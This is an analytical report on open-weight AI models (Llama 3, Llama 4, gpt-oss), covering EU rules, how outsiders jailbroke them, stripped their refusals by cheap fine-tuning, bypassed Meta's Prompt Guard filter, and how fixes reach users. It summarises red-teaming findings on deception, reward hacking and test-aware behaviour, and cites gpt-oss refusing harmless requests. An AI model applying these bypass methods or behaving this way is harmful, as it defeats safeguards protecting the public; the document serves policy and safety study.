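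A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would go further. The big AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it only to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after it has passed an independent risk evaluation.

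### What European law requires

The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers of the most capable models whether or not they publish the weights. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Models with a genuinely open licence are exempt from some of the act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

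Developers of such models must test them (including by red-teaming), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft loses most of its point once the developer publishes the weights. Under the act's preamble, developers should test "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, and the tests can be internal or independent. No regulator has to approve the release.

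The code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, is stricter. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also agree to make their tests match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. For models with published weights, those tests should include fine-tuning.

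Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. In some cases they may send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The office could still ask for changes to a hosted model at that point. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would only stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

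OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The three releases mostly fall outside these rules for now. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Llama 4 and to Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.

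OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, but the model was probably too small for the systemic-risk rules to apply. At full speed, an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, so the 2.1 million chip-hours of its main training run come to at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Of the three models, gpt-oss had the most thorough published safety test, yet it may be the one that European law would not have required anyone to test for systemic risk.

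## What the public found after the three releases

Outsiders bypassed the safety training of Llama 3 within days of its release and that of gpt-oss within hours. More careful studies took weeks or months. The table counts from the day of release. For Llama 3, that is the release of the first two models in April 2024, not of the 3.1 family in July.

| | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
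| Release | 18 April 2024 | 5 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| First published jailbreak | Within 3 days | No firm date | Within hours |
| First version without refusals | Within 2 days for the 8B model, 20 days for a good 70B version | No firm date | No firm date, but hundreds followed |
| First substantial independent study | 74 days | No firm date | Within 21 days |

The dates given for results are publication dates, so the first success may have come sooner. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, the same day as a podcast interview with Mark Zuckerberg (*On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*). Three days later Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models, published code for a jailbreak that it called "trivial". That date comes from *haizelabs/llama3-jailbreak* (2024), a listing on the news aggregator Best of AI. The jailbreak worked even though Llama 3 had done well on standard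 safety tests (The Decoder, *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*).

The first version without refusals required no skill at breaking safeguards, because Eric Hartford, Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes started from the pre-trained Llama 3 8B, which Meta had published without safety training. They taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse. The model's page on a hosting site, *dphn/dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b* (2024), gives the date as 20 April and tells users to add their own safeguards.

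Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, posted screenshots of gpt-oss giving instructions it should have refused. *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 7 August that the jailbreak had taken Pliny hours. The article also dates the release to 7 August, two days after the actual date, so the jailbreak could have taken somewhat longer than reported.

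### The price of removing Llama 3's refusals

The weakness that outsiders documented best in Llama 3, that fine-tuning can remove its safety training, was public before Meta released the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training of Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest Llama 2 model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Lermen and colleagues argued that developers should make fine-tuning a core part of their risk assessment before publishing weights.

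In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to Llama 3 for Palisade Research, where two of the earlier researchers also worked. Standard methods removed the 8B model's refusals in five minutes for less than 50 cents, and the 70B model's in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods took one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. He also removed the 8B model's refusals in half an hour on a free online service, and he expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

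Only one person has to pay for the fine-tuning, so its price matters less than it seems to. Volkov's changes fit into a file of less than 100 MB, which anybody can add to their own copy of Llama 3, including an attacker who knows nothing about fine-tuning.

To measure the effect, Volkov used the attack success rate, the standard score in this kind of research:

attack success rate = harmful requests that get a forbidden answer ÷ harmful requests tried

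He ran the altered models on HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests on subjects from chemical weapons to misinformation. The models complied about as often as other models do under the most effective jailbreaks in HarmBench's comparison. They did almost as well as the original Llama 3 on short versions of standard exam-style tests.

Volkov warned that the attack success rate counts attempts to answer, so a model that replied with nonsense could still get a high score. He thought the harmful answers looked "reasonably good to the naked eye" and planned to measure their quality later. For one of his three methods, he relied on weights that other researchers had already altered. The study is therefore strong evidence that Llama 3's refusals were cheap to remove, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help a criminal. Meta examined that question a few weeks later in its uplift studies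 of Llama 3.1.

### A filter that failed in six days

Meta released Llama 3.1 with several safety tools, including Prompt Guard, a small model meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections in text sent to the main model. Within six days, Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, found a simple way to bypass Prompt Guard.

Researchers at Robust Intelligence compared Prompt Guard's weights with those of the Microsoft model that Meta had fine-tuned to make it, and noticed that Meta's training had barely changed some of them. This led them to a way of disguising attacks. The company's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reports that Prompt Guard caught all 450 attacks in a test set before they were disguised and only one afterwards. The test set contained only attacks, so the first score is little evidence of how well Prompt Guard distinguishes attacks from harmless messages, but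 the second shows a serious failure to detect disguised attacks.

Robust Intelligence sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when other companies' safeguards look weak. But anyone can download Prompt Guard and repeat the test, so readers don't have to rely on the company's word. Meta acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix.

This is close to what supporters of the many-eyes argument describe. Within a week, outsiders used the weights to find a flaw that prompting alone might not have revealed, and they reported it to Meta, which accepted the report. They also published working code before Meta had finished the fix, which gave attackers the same information as Meta.

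### Testing Llama 4

The most detailed independent test of Llama 4 also comes from a company that sells a security product. Protect AI ran Recon, its tool for scanning models for weaknesses, on Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Its undated *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* reports that more than 450 attack prompts succeeded 56.7% of the time against Scout and 49% against Maverick. Jailbreaks were the most successful type of attack on Scout, at 67.3%.

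Protect AI rated both models as medium risk on its own scale, which combines the attack success rate with the severity and complexity of the attacks. Others can repeat the Prompt Guard test exactly but not this scan, because Protect AI didn't publish its attack prompts. The assessment is also inconsistent about prompt injection, describing Maverick as more vulnerable than Scout in one paragraph and more resistant in the next.

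Protect AI then put Llama Guard 4, the filter that Meta released with the models, in front of Scout. The filter blocked 66.2% of the attack prompts overall, but only 37% of those that tried to make the model reveal its hidden instructions. Some of the prompts that got through may have failed against the model itself. Protect AI still recommended the filter as a simple way to make Llama 4 safer.

The other notable finding about Llama 4 was the mismatch behind Maverick's LMArena score. Outsiders could correct a misleading impression of the model's quality soon after its release, early enough to help companies that were just starting to decide whether to use it.

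### OpenAI's public challenge

OpenAI opened a red-teaming challenge with a $500,000 prize fund on the day it released gpt-oss. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*, contestants had three weeks, until 26 August, to submit up to five flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Judges from several AI companies, including OpenAI, scored each flaw on how severe and widespread its harm could be, whether it was new and whether others could reproduce it.

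OpenAI asked contestants to look for subtle kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, hidden goals, sabotage, leaking data and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the task. It did not ask them to find out whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking, which it had already tested for before release.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, praised the contest but noted that it gave little attention to familiar problems such as misinformation, sexual images of children and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Rewarding novelty makes sense if OpenAI already knows about the familiar problems, but Weedon pointed out that OpenAI hadn't made clear which flaws it knew about or whether it had dealt with them. She also wanted the company to report which findings led to changes.

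The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German machine-learning centre. The contest was much larger than the outside review before release, and participants could publish their findings without asking OpenAI.

### What the contestants found

One of the ten winning teams came from Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI, and University College London. Holistic AI (2025) says the team received $50,000. The team's paper, *Mind the Gap* (2025), compares attacks on gpt-oss-20b alone with attacks on an agent that uses the model to carry out tasks. The team picked 50 harmful goals at random from HarmBench and dropped 12 that the model didn't refuse when asked directly. It then tried the other 38 in both settings and found weaknesses that appeared only when the model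 worked as an agent.

This matters to companies because many will use the model to run software tools as well as answer questions. But the team tested the model only at its lowest reasoning setting, and it may detect more of the attacks when it reasons for longer.

Charles Ye and Jasmine C. found that gpt-oss-20b could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about what OpenAI's rules allow. They supported this by training a small program to recognise from the model's internal activity which part of a conversation it was processing. The program classified the user's text as the model's own reasoning. Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the flaw also affected o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

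Shuo Chen and colleagues placed in the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safety training that relies on the model's reasoning. Durner looked at, among other things, whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. A mistake in one baseline of his entry reversed the direction of a result. He corrected it in *Kaggle OpenAI gpt-oss Red Teaming Challenge*, where he also published the prompts, code and settings needed to repeat the work.

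Most entrants lacked OpenAI's resources but didn't need them. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), another paper from the challenge, describes experiments on data-centre chips and on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The researchers wanted to compare their attacks with three already posted online. They asked the creators of one for its code but got no reply before the deadline, so they rebuilt the attack from a blog post.

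Researchers often keep attack code private because criminals could use it. But this makes it harder for others to check their results, even when everyone has the same weights.

### How robust was gpt-oss-20b?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, an AI security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours trying to break the same model. They called it "exceptionally robust" to jailbreaks that use prompts alone, but reported that with enough attempts by hand they could get it to answer every harmful request they tried.

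Both statements can be true. For a larger test, the team had another AI model write eight versions of each request in HarmBench. Trying different wordings, the attack worked on about 85% of the requests. If each request got eight attempts and each attempt was a fresh chance, a success rate of only 21% per attempt would be enough, because

1 − (1 − 0.21)^8 ≈ 0.85

Attackers would usually meet a refusal on the first try but succeed if they kept trying, and nobody is watching for repeated attempts on downloaded weights.

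The team counted an answer as a success if it contained any substantive harmful information, even alongside warnings, and expected a stricter standard to give a much lower rate. When the model complied, its answers were often short, and its sexual content broke down into nonsense. The team suspected that OpenAI had filtered such material out of the training data.

The team also found that about 75% of refusals mentioned the model's policy, compared with about 30% of harmful answers. In some cases the model invented a policy that allowed the request. The team could see this just by reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI leaves visible in gpt-oss but usually hides from users of its closed models.

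Users also had the opposite complaint. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a blog post by thezvi from the week of the release, collects examples of gpt-oss refusing harmless requests or becoming confused when a user typed song lyrics. People may want a version without refusals for that reason rather than to hurt anybody.

According to the same post, early tests could be misleading because some hosting companies had set up gpt-oss incorrectly, which can make a model perform much worse.

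Success rates from different studies also can't be compared directly. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring attack success rate in earlier research, most with their own sets of requests. The Chicago team and the *Quant Fever* paper used different AI models to judge the answers. So Protect AI's 49% for Maverick and the Chicago team's 85% for gpt-oss-20b don't show that Maverick was safer.

### Which findings were surprises?

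Meta and OpenAI both looked for jailbreaks before release but missed the ones that outsiders found within days. Meta's red team concentrated on prompts, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to withstand jailbreak prompts. A new jailbreak does not necessarily show that testing was careless, since no team can try every possible prompt. The Prompt Guard failure is harder to excuse because Meta built the filter to catch attacks, had both sets of weights, and could have made the same comparison as Robust Intelligence.

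Other findings were about questions that reviewers hadn't asked. Meta's published tests for Llama 3 and 3.1 don't measure how cheaply somebody could remove the refusals, although Lermen and colleagues had published a result on this six months before Llama 3 was released. For gpt-oss, OpenAI limited its outside reviewers to catastrophic risks in biology and hacking, so they weren't asked to look for weaknesses in the model as an agent. OpenAI may have tested for some of these itself.

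thezvi raised a danger that OpenAI's model card doesn't mention. Competitors could train their own models on gpt-oss's written reasoning and learn something of how OpenAI had trained it. thezvi thought this made the release a mistake, even if the direct risk of misuse was small. Supporters of open models would count some of the same copying as a benefit, since spreading useful methods is one reason to publish weights.

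OpenAI had acknowledged the most widespread problem in advance, writing in the model card for its gpt-oss models that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" and that it would then be unable to intervene. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed that have appeared since its release. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

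OpenAI also disclosed a smaller weakness in the model card. Its scores showed that gpt-oss-20b was poor at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, while the larger model did reasonably well. Ye and Jasmine C. attacked this same ability, so their contribution was to explain part of the failure and show that a closed model failed in the same way.

The public found much less about the question OpenAI had based its release decision on. The Chicago team and Holistic AI attacked the published model only with prompts. The published weights make it possible to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, but few people who could do so have a reason to pay for it.

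Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed OpenAI's reasoning and was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, according to thezvi's summary. He estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have reached OpenAI's High level, but thought that releasing it made the world safer overall. Greenblatt could make this assessment because OpenAI had published its methods and results. If OpenAI had published them a month before the weights, he could have made it while the company could still reconsider the release.

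### What outsiders could do only with the weights

The best general evidence for the many-eyes side comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. They did so in 50 of the 100 Llama 3 papers reviewed, although Meta had released that model only in April 2024.

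Miller and colleagues also examined 137 papers that used closed models. Researchers in those papers did almost nothing but send prompts and read the answers. With open weights, they could do much more:

| Use in research | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Further pre-training on general text | Yes |
| Compressing a model | Yes |
| Combining models | Yes |
| Measuring how models run on different hardware | Yes |
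| Modifying a model in other ways | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for a task | Mostly |
| Examining a model's internal workings | Mostly |
| Prompting | No |

The study doesn't count how many papers found a safety flaw. Much of the work that strictly needs the weights aims to make models cheaper or more useful. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals matter most for safety, and companies with closed models could offer more of both. Miller and colleagues think these companies hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

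Open weights also make results easier to check later. Once a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it. People can still download the version of Llama 3 that Volkov altered and repeat his experiment, because nobody can withdraw the weights, which is also why a release is risky.

Research on an open model can also help the users of closed ones. Ye and Jasmine C. needed access to gpt-oss-20b's internal activity to explain the flaw they had found in it. When the same attack worked on o4-mini, OpenAI had a better idea of why, and it could still change o4-mini or the filters around it. Casper and colleagues mention a similar benefit from DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable ones.

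The same knowledge can help attackers. One of the three methods Volkov used to remove Llama 3's refusals came from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The researchers wanted to understand how models represent the decision to refuse. Their result improved the understanding of safety training, but it also made that training cheaper to remove.

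The table brings together the evidence on the three releases. "No known change" means there is no public record of the developer changing the released weights in response to these findings, though it may have used the findings in later models.

| | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed it before release | Meta's staff and unnamed outside experts (documented for 3.1 only) | Unnamed experts, possibly all from Meta | OpenAI's staff, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang |
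| Which version they reviewed | A version without refusals for phishing, not stated for the uplift studies | Not stated whether any version lacked refusals | OpenAI and SecureBio tested gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for harm, while the methodology reviewers saw a trial run on o4-mini |
| What outsiders found afterwards | A jailbreak within 3 days, refusals removable for less than $2.50, and a way past Prompt Guard | About half of a vendor's attacks succeeded, and the advertised LMArena score came from a different version | A jailbreak within hours, hundreds of versions without refusals, and weaknesses in agents and in the model's reasoning |
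| What the developer changed | Meta said it was working on a fix for Prompt Guard, with no known change to the main models | No known change, though LMArena revised its policies | No known change |

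## What a flaw found after release can still change

Neither Meta nor OpenAI is known to have changed the published weights of Llama 3, Llama 4 or gpt-oss in response to flaws that outsiders found. A corrected version would have helped only the people who switched to it, because the old files would still have worked. How much a late discovery helps therefore depends on who has copies and whether they want the correction.

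### The model Microsoft couldn't take back

A developer that regrets a release can delete its own page and ask hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove other copies. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined misuser can still get the files from anybody who saved them or uploaded them elsewhere.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published a family of models called WizardLM-2, and Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority quotes the team's apology of 16 April, which said that the researchers were unfamiliar with a new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for insults, threats and other offensive output. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to an employee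 cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft withdrew the models because the team had skipped a test, before anyone had shown that they would fail it.

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The page for one re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people share copies and which the owner can't revoke for anyone who follows its terms. The deletion may even have helped the model spread. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, from OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, describes a surge of interest from people who assumed the model must be toxic.

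The re-upload's page has since shown 9,808 downloads in one month, though one program can fetch the same files many times, so this isn't a count of people. Companies also went on running the model for customers. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosting companies, and according to its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, none of them has offered the model since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. OpenRouter gives no reason, but competition from newer models probably did more to end the model's commercial use than Microsoft's change of mind. Anyone who kept the files can still run the model.

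### How a fix reaches users

Fix uptake is the share of harmful or vulnerable use that a corrected version reaches. The table compares how a fix reaches users in three settings.

| | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | Usually a few lines of code | The model, or the filters around it | The weights, through more training |
| How users get the change | From an automatic updater or a download | With the next request they send | By hearing of the new version, downloading it and replacing the old one |
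| What slows it down | Owners who postpone updates | Little, once the provider has decided | Owners' own modifications, which they must repeat and test on the new version |
| What happens to the old version | It stays on machines whose owners don't update | Users lose access to it | It keeps working for everyone who has it |

Patches for ordinary software can reach devices quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of the devices registered with it and eleven days to force a restart. The owners of these devices have signed up for automatic updates, so the figures are closer to a best case than an average.

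No comparable figure exists for open-weight models, partly because developers can't see who is running a downloaded copy. It is likely to be lower, because a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own notes, for example, would have to repeat that work on the corrected version and check that nothing else had changed. So would anyone who has published a modified or compressed version for others to use. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one of them can cause related failures across all the applications.

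A corrected version can still reach the many people who use an open-weight model through a hosting company and never download it. If the company replaces the old version with the corrected one, all those customers get the fix at once, as they would with a closed model. A developer that finds a serious flaw could get the fix to much of the model's ordinary use by persuading a few hosts to switch.

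Uptake of a fix has to be measured by how much of the harmful or vulnerable use it reaches, because counting copies or users can be badly misleading. If 95% of a model's users switch to a version with stronger refusals, and the remaining 5% include everyone who was using it to commit fraud, uptake by number of users is 95%, but the fix has prevented no fraud.

### Does the holder want the fix?

The flaws that outsiders find in open-weight models fall into two groups, depending on whether the person holding the copy would want a cure.

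Holders of a model have a reason to update it when they are among the people a flaw can hurt, just as the operator of a vulnerable web server does. A company that uses a model to read its customers' emails wants a fix for prompt injection, which could make the model leak the company's data. A programmer wants a model that writes secure code, because the security holes would otherwise end up in the programmer's own product. Both would also want to remove any backdoor.

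Somebody who uses a model to write phishing messages has no reason to install stronger refusals. The public sees the model's compliance as a flaw, but this person wants it. Most of those who would install the stronger refusals are businesses that serve the public, and they were never the main danger.

The division depends on what the holder wants, and a holder may want to keep a flaw that harms them. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 harmed some users, and some of them may have liked it. If they had been running it on their own computers, they might have refused the correction.

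Misusers may also want some fixes. For example, a criminal who uses a model to carry out tasks on the internet doesn't want other people's hidden instructions to hijack it. Developers could combine such fixes with stronger refusals to give misusers a reason to upgrade, but as long as fine-tuning can strip the refusals from the new version too, misusers can get the fixes without the refusals.

Even people who hold a copy of a model and want a fix may decide it isn't worth it. Restoring refusals can make the model turn down more harmless requests, which users of gpt-oss already complained about. A programmer can also go years without noticing that a model habitually writes insecure code, so someone has to convince the programmer there is a problem before it gets fixed.

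### What research on software security found

Security researchers have argued about many eyes for decades, and their results help to show which parts of the argument carry over to weights.

The computer scientist Ross Anderson gave the classic neutral answer in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Under ideal conditions, he argued, publishing a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from a result about large programs: after people have spent *t* hours finding and removing bugs, the remaining ones show up at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant for that program. Suppose that hiding the code makes every hour of searching λ times less productive. The defenders' *t* hours then count as only t/λ, so they leave more bugs behind. But the attackers' hours are λ times less productive too, and the two effects cancel out:

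(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

This is the same rate as for the open program. Anderson then discussed how real systems depart from the ideal, for example because a company has little incentive to fix its bugs.

Downloaded weights depart from it in a particularly important way. In Anderson's calculation, every bug that the defenders find disappears from the program the attackers face. If the holder of a model never updates, the bugs that the public finds after release stay in that copy, and only the testing done before release counts. Suppose that a developer tests a system for 100 hours and the public then tests it for another 900. With software that everyone updates, the failure rate falls from K/100 to K/1000, a tenth of what it was. If only 10% of use moves to the corrected version, the average rate is

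0.1 × K/1000 + 0.9 × K/100 = 0.0091K

which is just 9% lower than before the public started. The attackers, meanwhile, get the full benefit of having the weights.

The 2001 paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argued that keeping a defence secret helps mostly against a first attack, or against attackers who can't learn from earlier attempts. It also argued that, because software has many bugs, openness was more likely to help than hurt in the long run. Attackers can learn a great deal from a downloaded model, since nobody sees their failed attempts.

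A newer analysis favors openness more firmly. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to model well-meaning and malicious hackers choosing which systems to examine, and finds that open systems are more secure than closed ones. This result holds as long as some share of the well-meaning hackers, however small, can examine open systems at no cost. That is a reasonable simplification for a program that volunteers read in their spare time, and for less demanding work on open weights, such as trying jailbreaks on a model that runs on an ordinary computer. It fits much less well for testing how dangerous a model becomes after heavy fine-tuning, which few people can afford to do.

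#### Do the flaws ever run out?

Finding and fixing flaws makes a program safer in the long run only if it removes a noticeable share of the flaws the program contains. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), studied records of published vulnerabilities and found no clear evidence that it does. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, attackers might never have found the one that a well-meaning researcher reports. They then learn about it from the report, and everyone who hasn't installed the fix is worse off.

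Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over the years, as one would expect if fewer remained. But half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported, in a project whose developers were unusually devoted to security.

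Heartbleed is a famous example of a flaw that took a long time to find. It was in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could read the faulty code from early 2012, but the flaw became known only in April 2014, after two teams found it independently at about the same time. A fix came out with the announcement, but careful operators also had to replace their keys, because an attacker might already have copied them.

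Rescorla's doubt applies most strongly to jailbreaks. When a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak, attackers can look for another among a practically endless supply of prompts. Backdoors and faulty filters are more like bugs in OpenBSD, since a model is unlikely to contain a great many, so finding one is real progress. But if backdoors took as long to find as OpenBSD's flaws, half would still be hidden after 2.6 years, about as long as OpenRouter's hosting companies kept offering WizardLM-2.

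### When the fix tells attackers where to look

Publishing a software fix has always started a race between attackers and users who haven't updated, because the changed lines reveal where the old version was weak. Defenders used to have a reasonable amount of time to update. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

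AI has shortened the time between a published fix and a working attack. In Anthropic's own study, its closed model Claude Mythos Preview turned 18 recent Firefox patches into eight working attacks without human help. Open-weight models aren't far behind. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. According to the Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each took the model 12 to 48 hours, and a similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about $100,000. Epoch cautioned that a better model might succeed.

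Keeping a flaw's details secret until most people have updated may no longer work well either. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes someone who found that an AI agent could work out an attack from only a rough idea of the flaw. Open-source projects often repair a flaw privately before announcing it, and a single rumour could now be enough for attackers to exploit it first.

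Releasing corrected weights can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare them with the old ones. Robust Intelligence got past Prompt Guard by comparing two sets of weights. The danger is greatest with a backdoor. If a researcher publishes the phrase that triggers it, any attacker can use it against companies that haven't yet replaced their copies, and these companies may need weeks to redo their fine-tuning. Publishing another way to remove refusals helps attackers much less, because they already have several.

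Defenders also use AI to find flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla, which makes the browser, said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them. The code had been public for years, as had the code of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, where Mythos also found old flaws.

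According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos. Some of this is presumably a backlog that AI helped to clear, but it also leaves people with many more fixes to install. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes security so far as favouring attackers, who need only one weak spot, and presents the new tools as a chance for defenders to catch up. If finding flaws becomes easy, installing the fixes becomes the slow part, as it already was for open-weight models.

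### What a late finding can still improve

A discovery that comes too late for the published copies can still help in other ways.

A developer can still correct the flaw in the model's next version. For example, if outsiders find that a model knows too much about a dangerous subject, the developer can filter material on that subject out of the next training run. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate what the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

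Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering training data caused no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may affect useful abilities as well. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information, for example through web search. And researchers can't yet say reliably which training material produces which ability, so a developer can't tell exactly what to remove, even from a precise finding about a model's behaviour.

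A safer new model can avoid adding to the danger from an earlier one, but it doesn't reduce that danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever published model is most helpful, and an old one will do if it is good enough. A flaw found after release may therefore matter most when it leads a developer not to publish the weights of a stronger model.

Defences outside the model can remove some of the danger. GLM 5.3's weights were public when Epoch tested it, so Z.AI could do nothing about the copies people already had. But the attacks in the test relied on a previously unpublished flaw in Firefox. Epoch told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before Epoch's report came out. People who update their browser are now safe from that particular attack, no matter how many copies of GLM 5.3 exist.

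The same approach could work in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. If researchers discovered that a published model could guide a novice through one difficult step of making a pathogen, these companies could tighten their checks on whatever that step requires. Bengio and colleagues list such screening, vaccine stockpiles against biological attacks, and offline backups against ransomware among the measures that make societies more resilient, but they found little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures work against AI-related threats. A new vaccine also takes far longer than a browser patch, which can go out within days.

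To aim these defences, defenders need to know how people are misusing models that nobody can monitor. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and the modified versions that people upload publicly. These signs won't reveal misuse that stays private, but they can show which kinds of misuse are spreading.

Findings made after release can also help people who haven't yet chosen a model. Days after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, OctoAI had the testing company Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed, using 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% on average across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for its base model. OctoAI was already renting WizardLM-2 to customers, so it had an interest in a good result, but the scores suggest that the withdrawn model was less likely to insult people than the base model, which remained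 available. Toxicity tests don't cover weapons or hacking.

Buyers should still read such comparisons closely. OctoAI also reported an average of 92.93% for an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which made WizardLM-2 look clearly better. But the nine category scores it published for Mixtral average 98.49%, slightly above WizardLM-2. The other two averages match their category scores, so the 92.93% is probably a mistake. The weights of these models are still available, so anyone can run a similar test.

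Findings also have to reach the people who use a model. The re-upload of WizardLM-2 repeats Microsoft's original announcement, including its praise for the model, but doesn't mention the withdrawal or the missed test. Someone who finds it could easily mistake it for an ordinary Microsoft release.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to compare a flaw that reviewers find before release with one that the public finds afterwards.

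Suppose that a published model contains a flaw that causes 10 units of harm a month, and that people use the model for 24 months after its release. Misuse begins one month after release, so if nobody fixes the flaw it causes 23 × 10 = 230 units of harm. The public is certain to find it, and the developer has a corrected version ready two months after release, when 22 months remain. If the correction reaches a share *u* of the harmful use, it avoids

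22 × 10 × u = 220u

units of harm. With perfect uptake this would be nearly everything, and with none it would be nothing.

Now suppose that ten reviewers examine the model before release. Each has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, which is a pessimistic assumption about people who may have only a week or two. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. If a find before release prevents all 230 units, the review is worth about 22 units on average. A certain discovery by the public is therefore worth more than this weak review only if 220u is greater than 22, which means that *u* must be above about 0.1.

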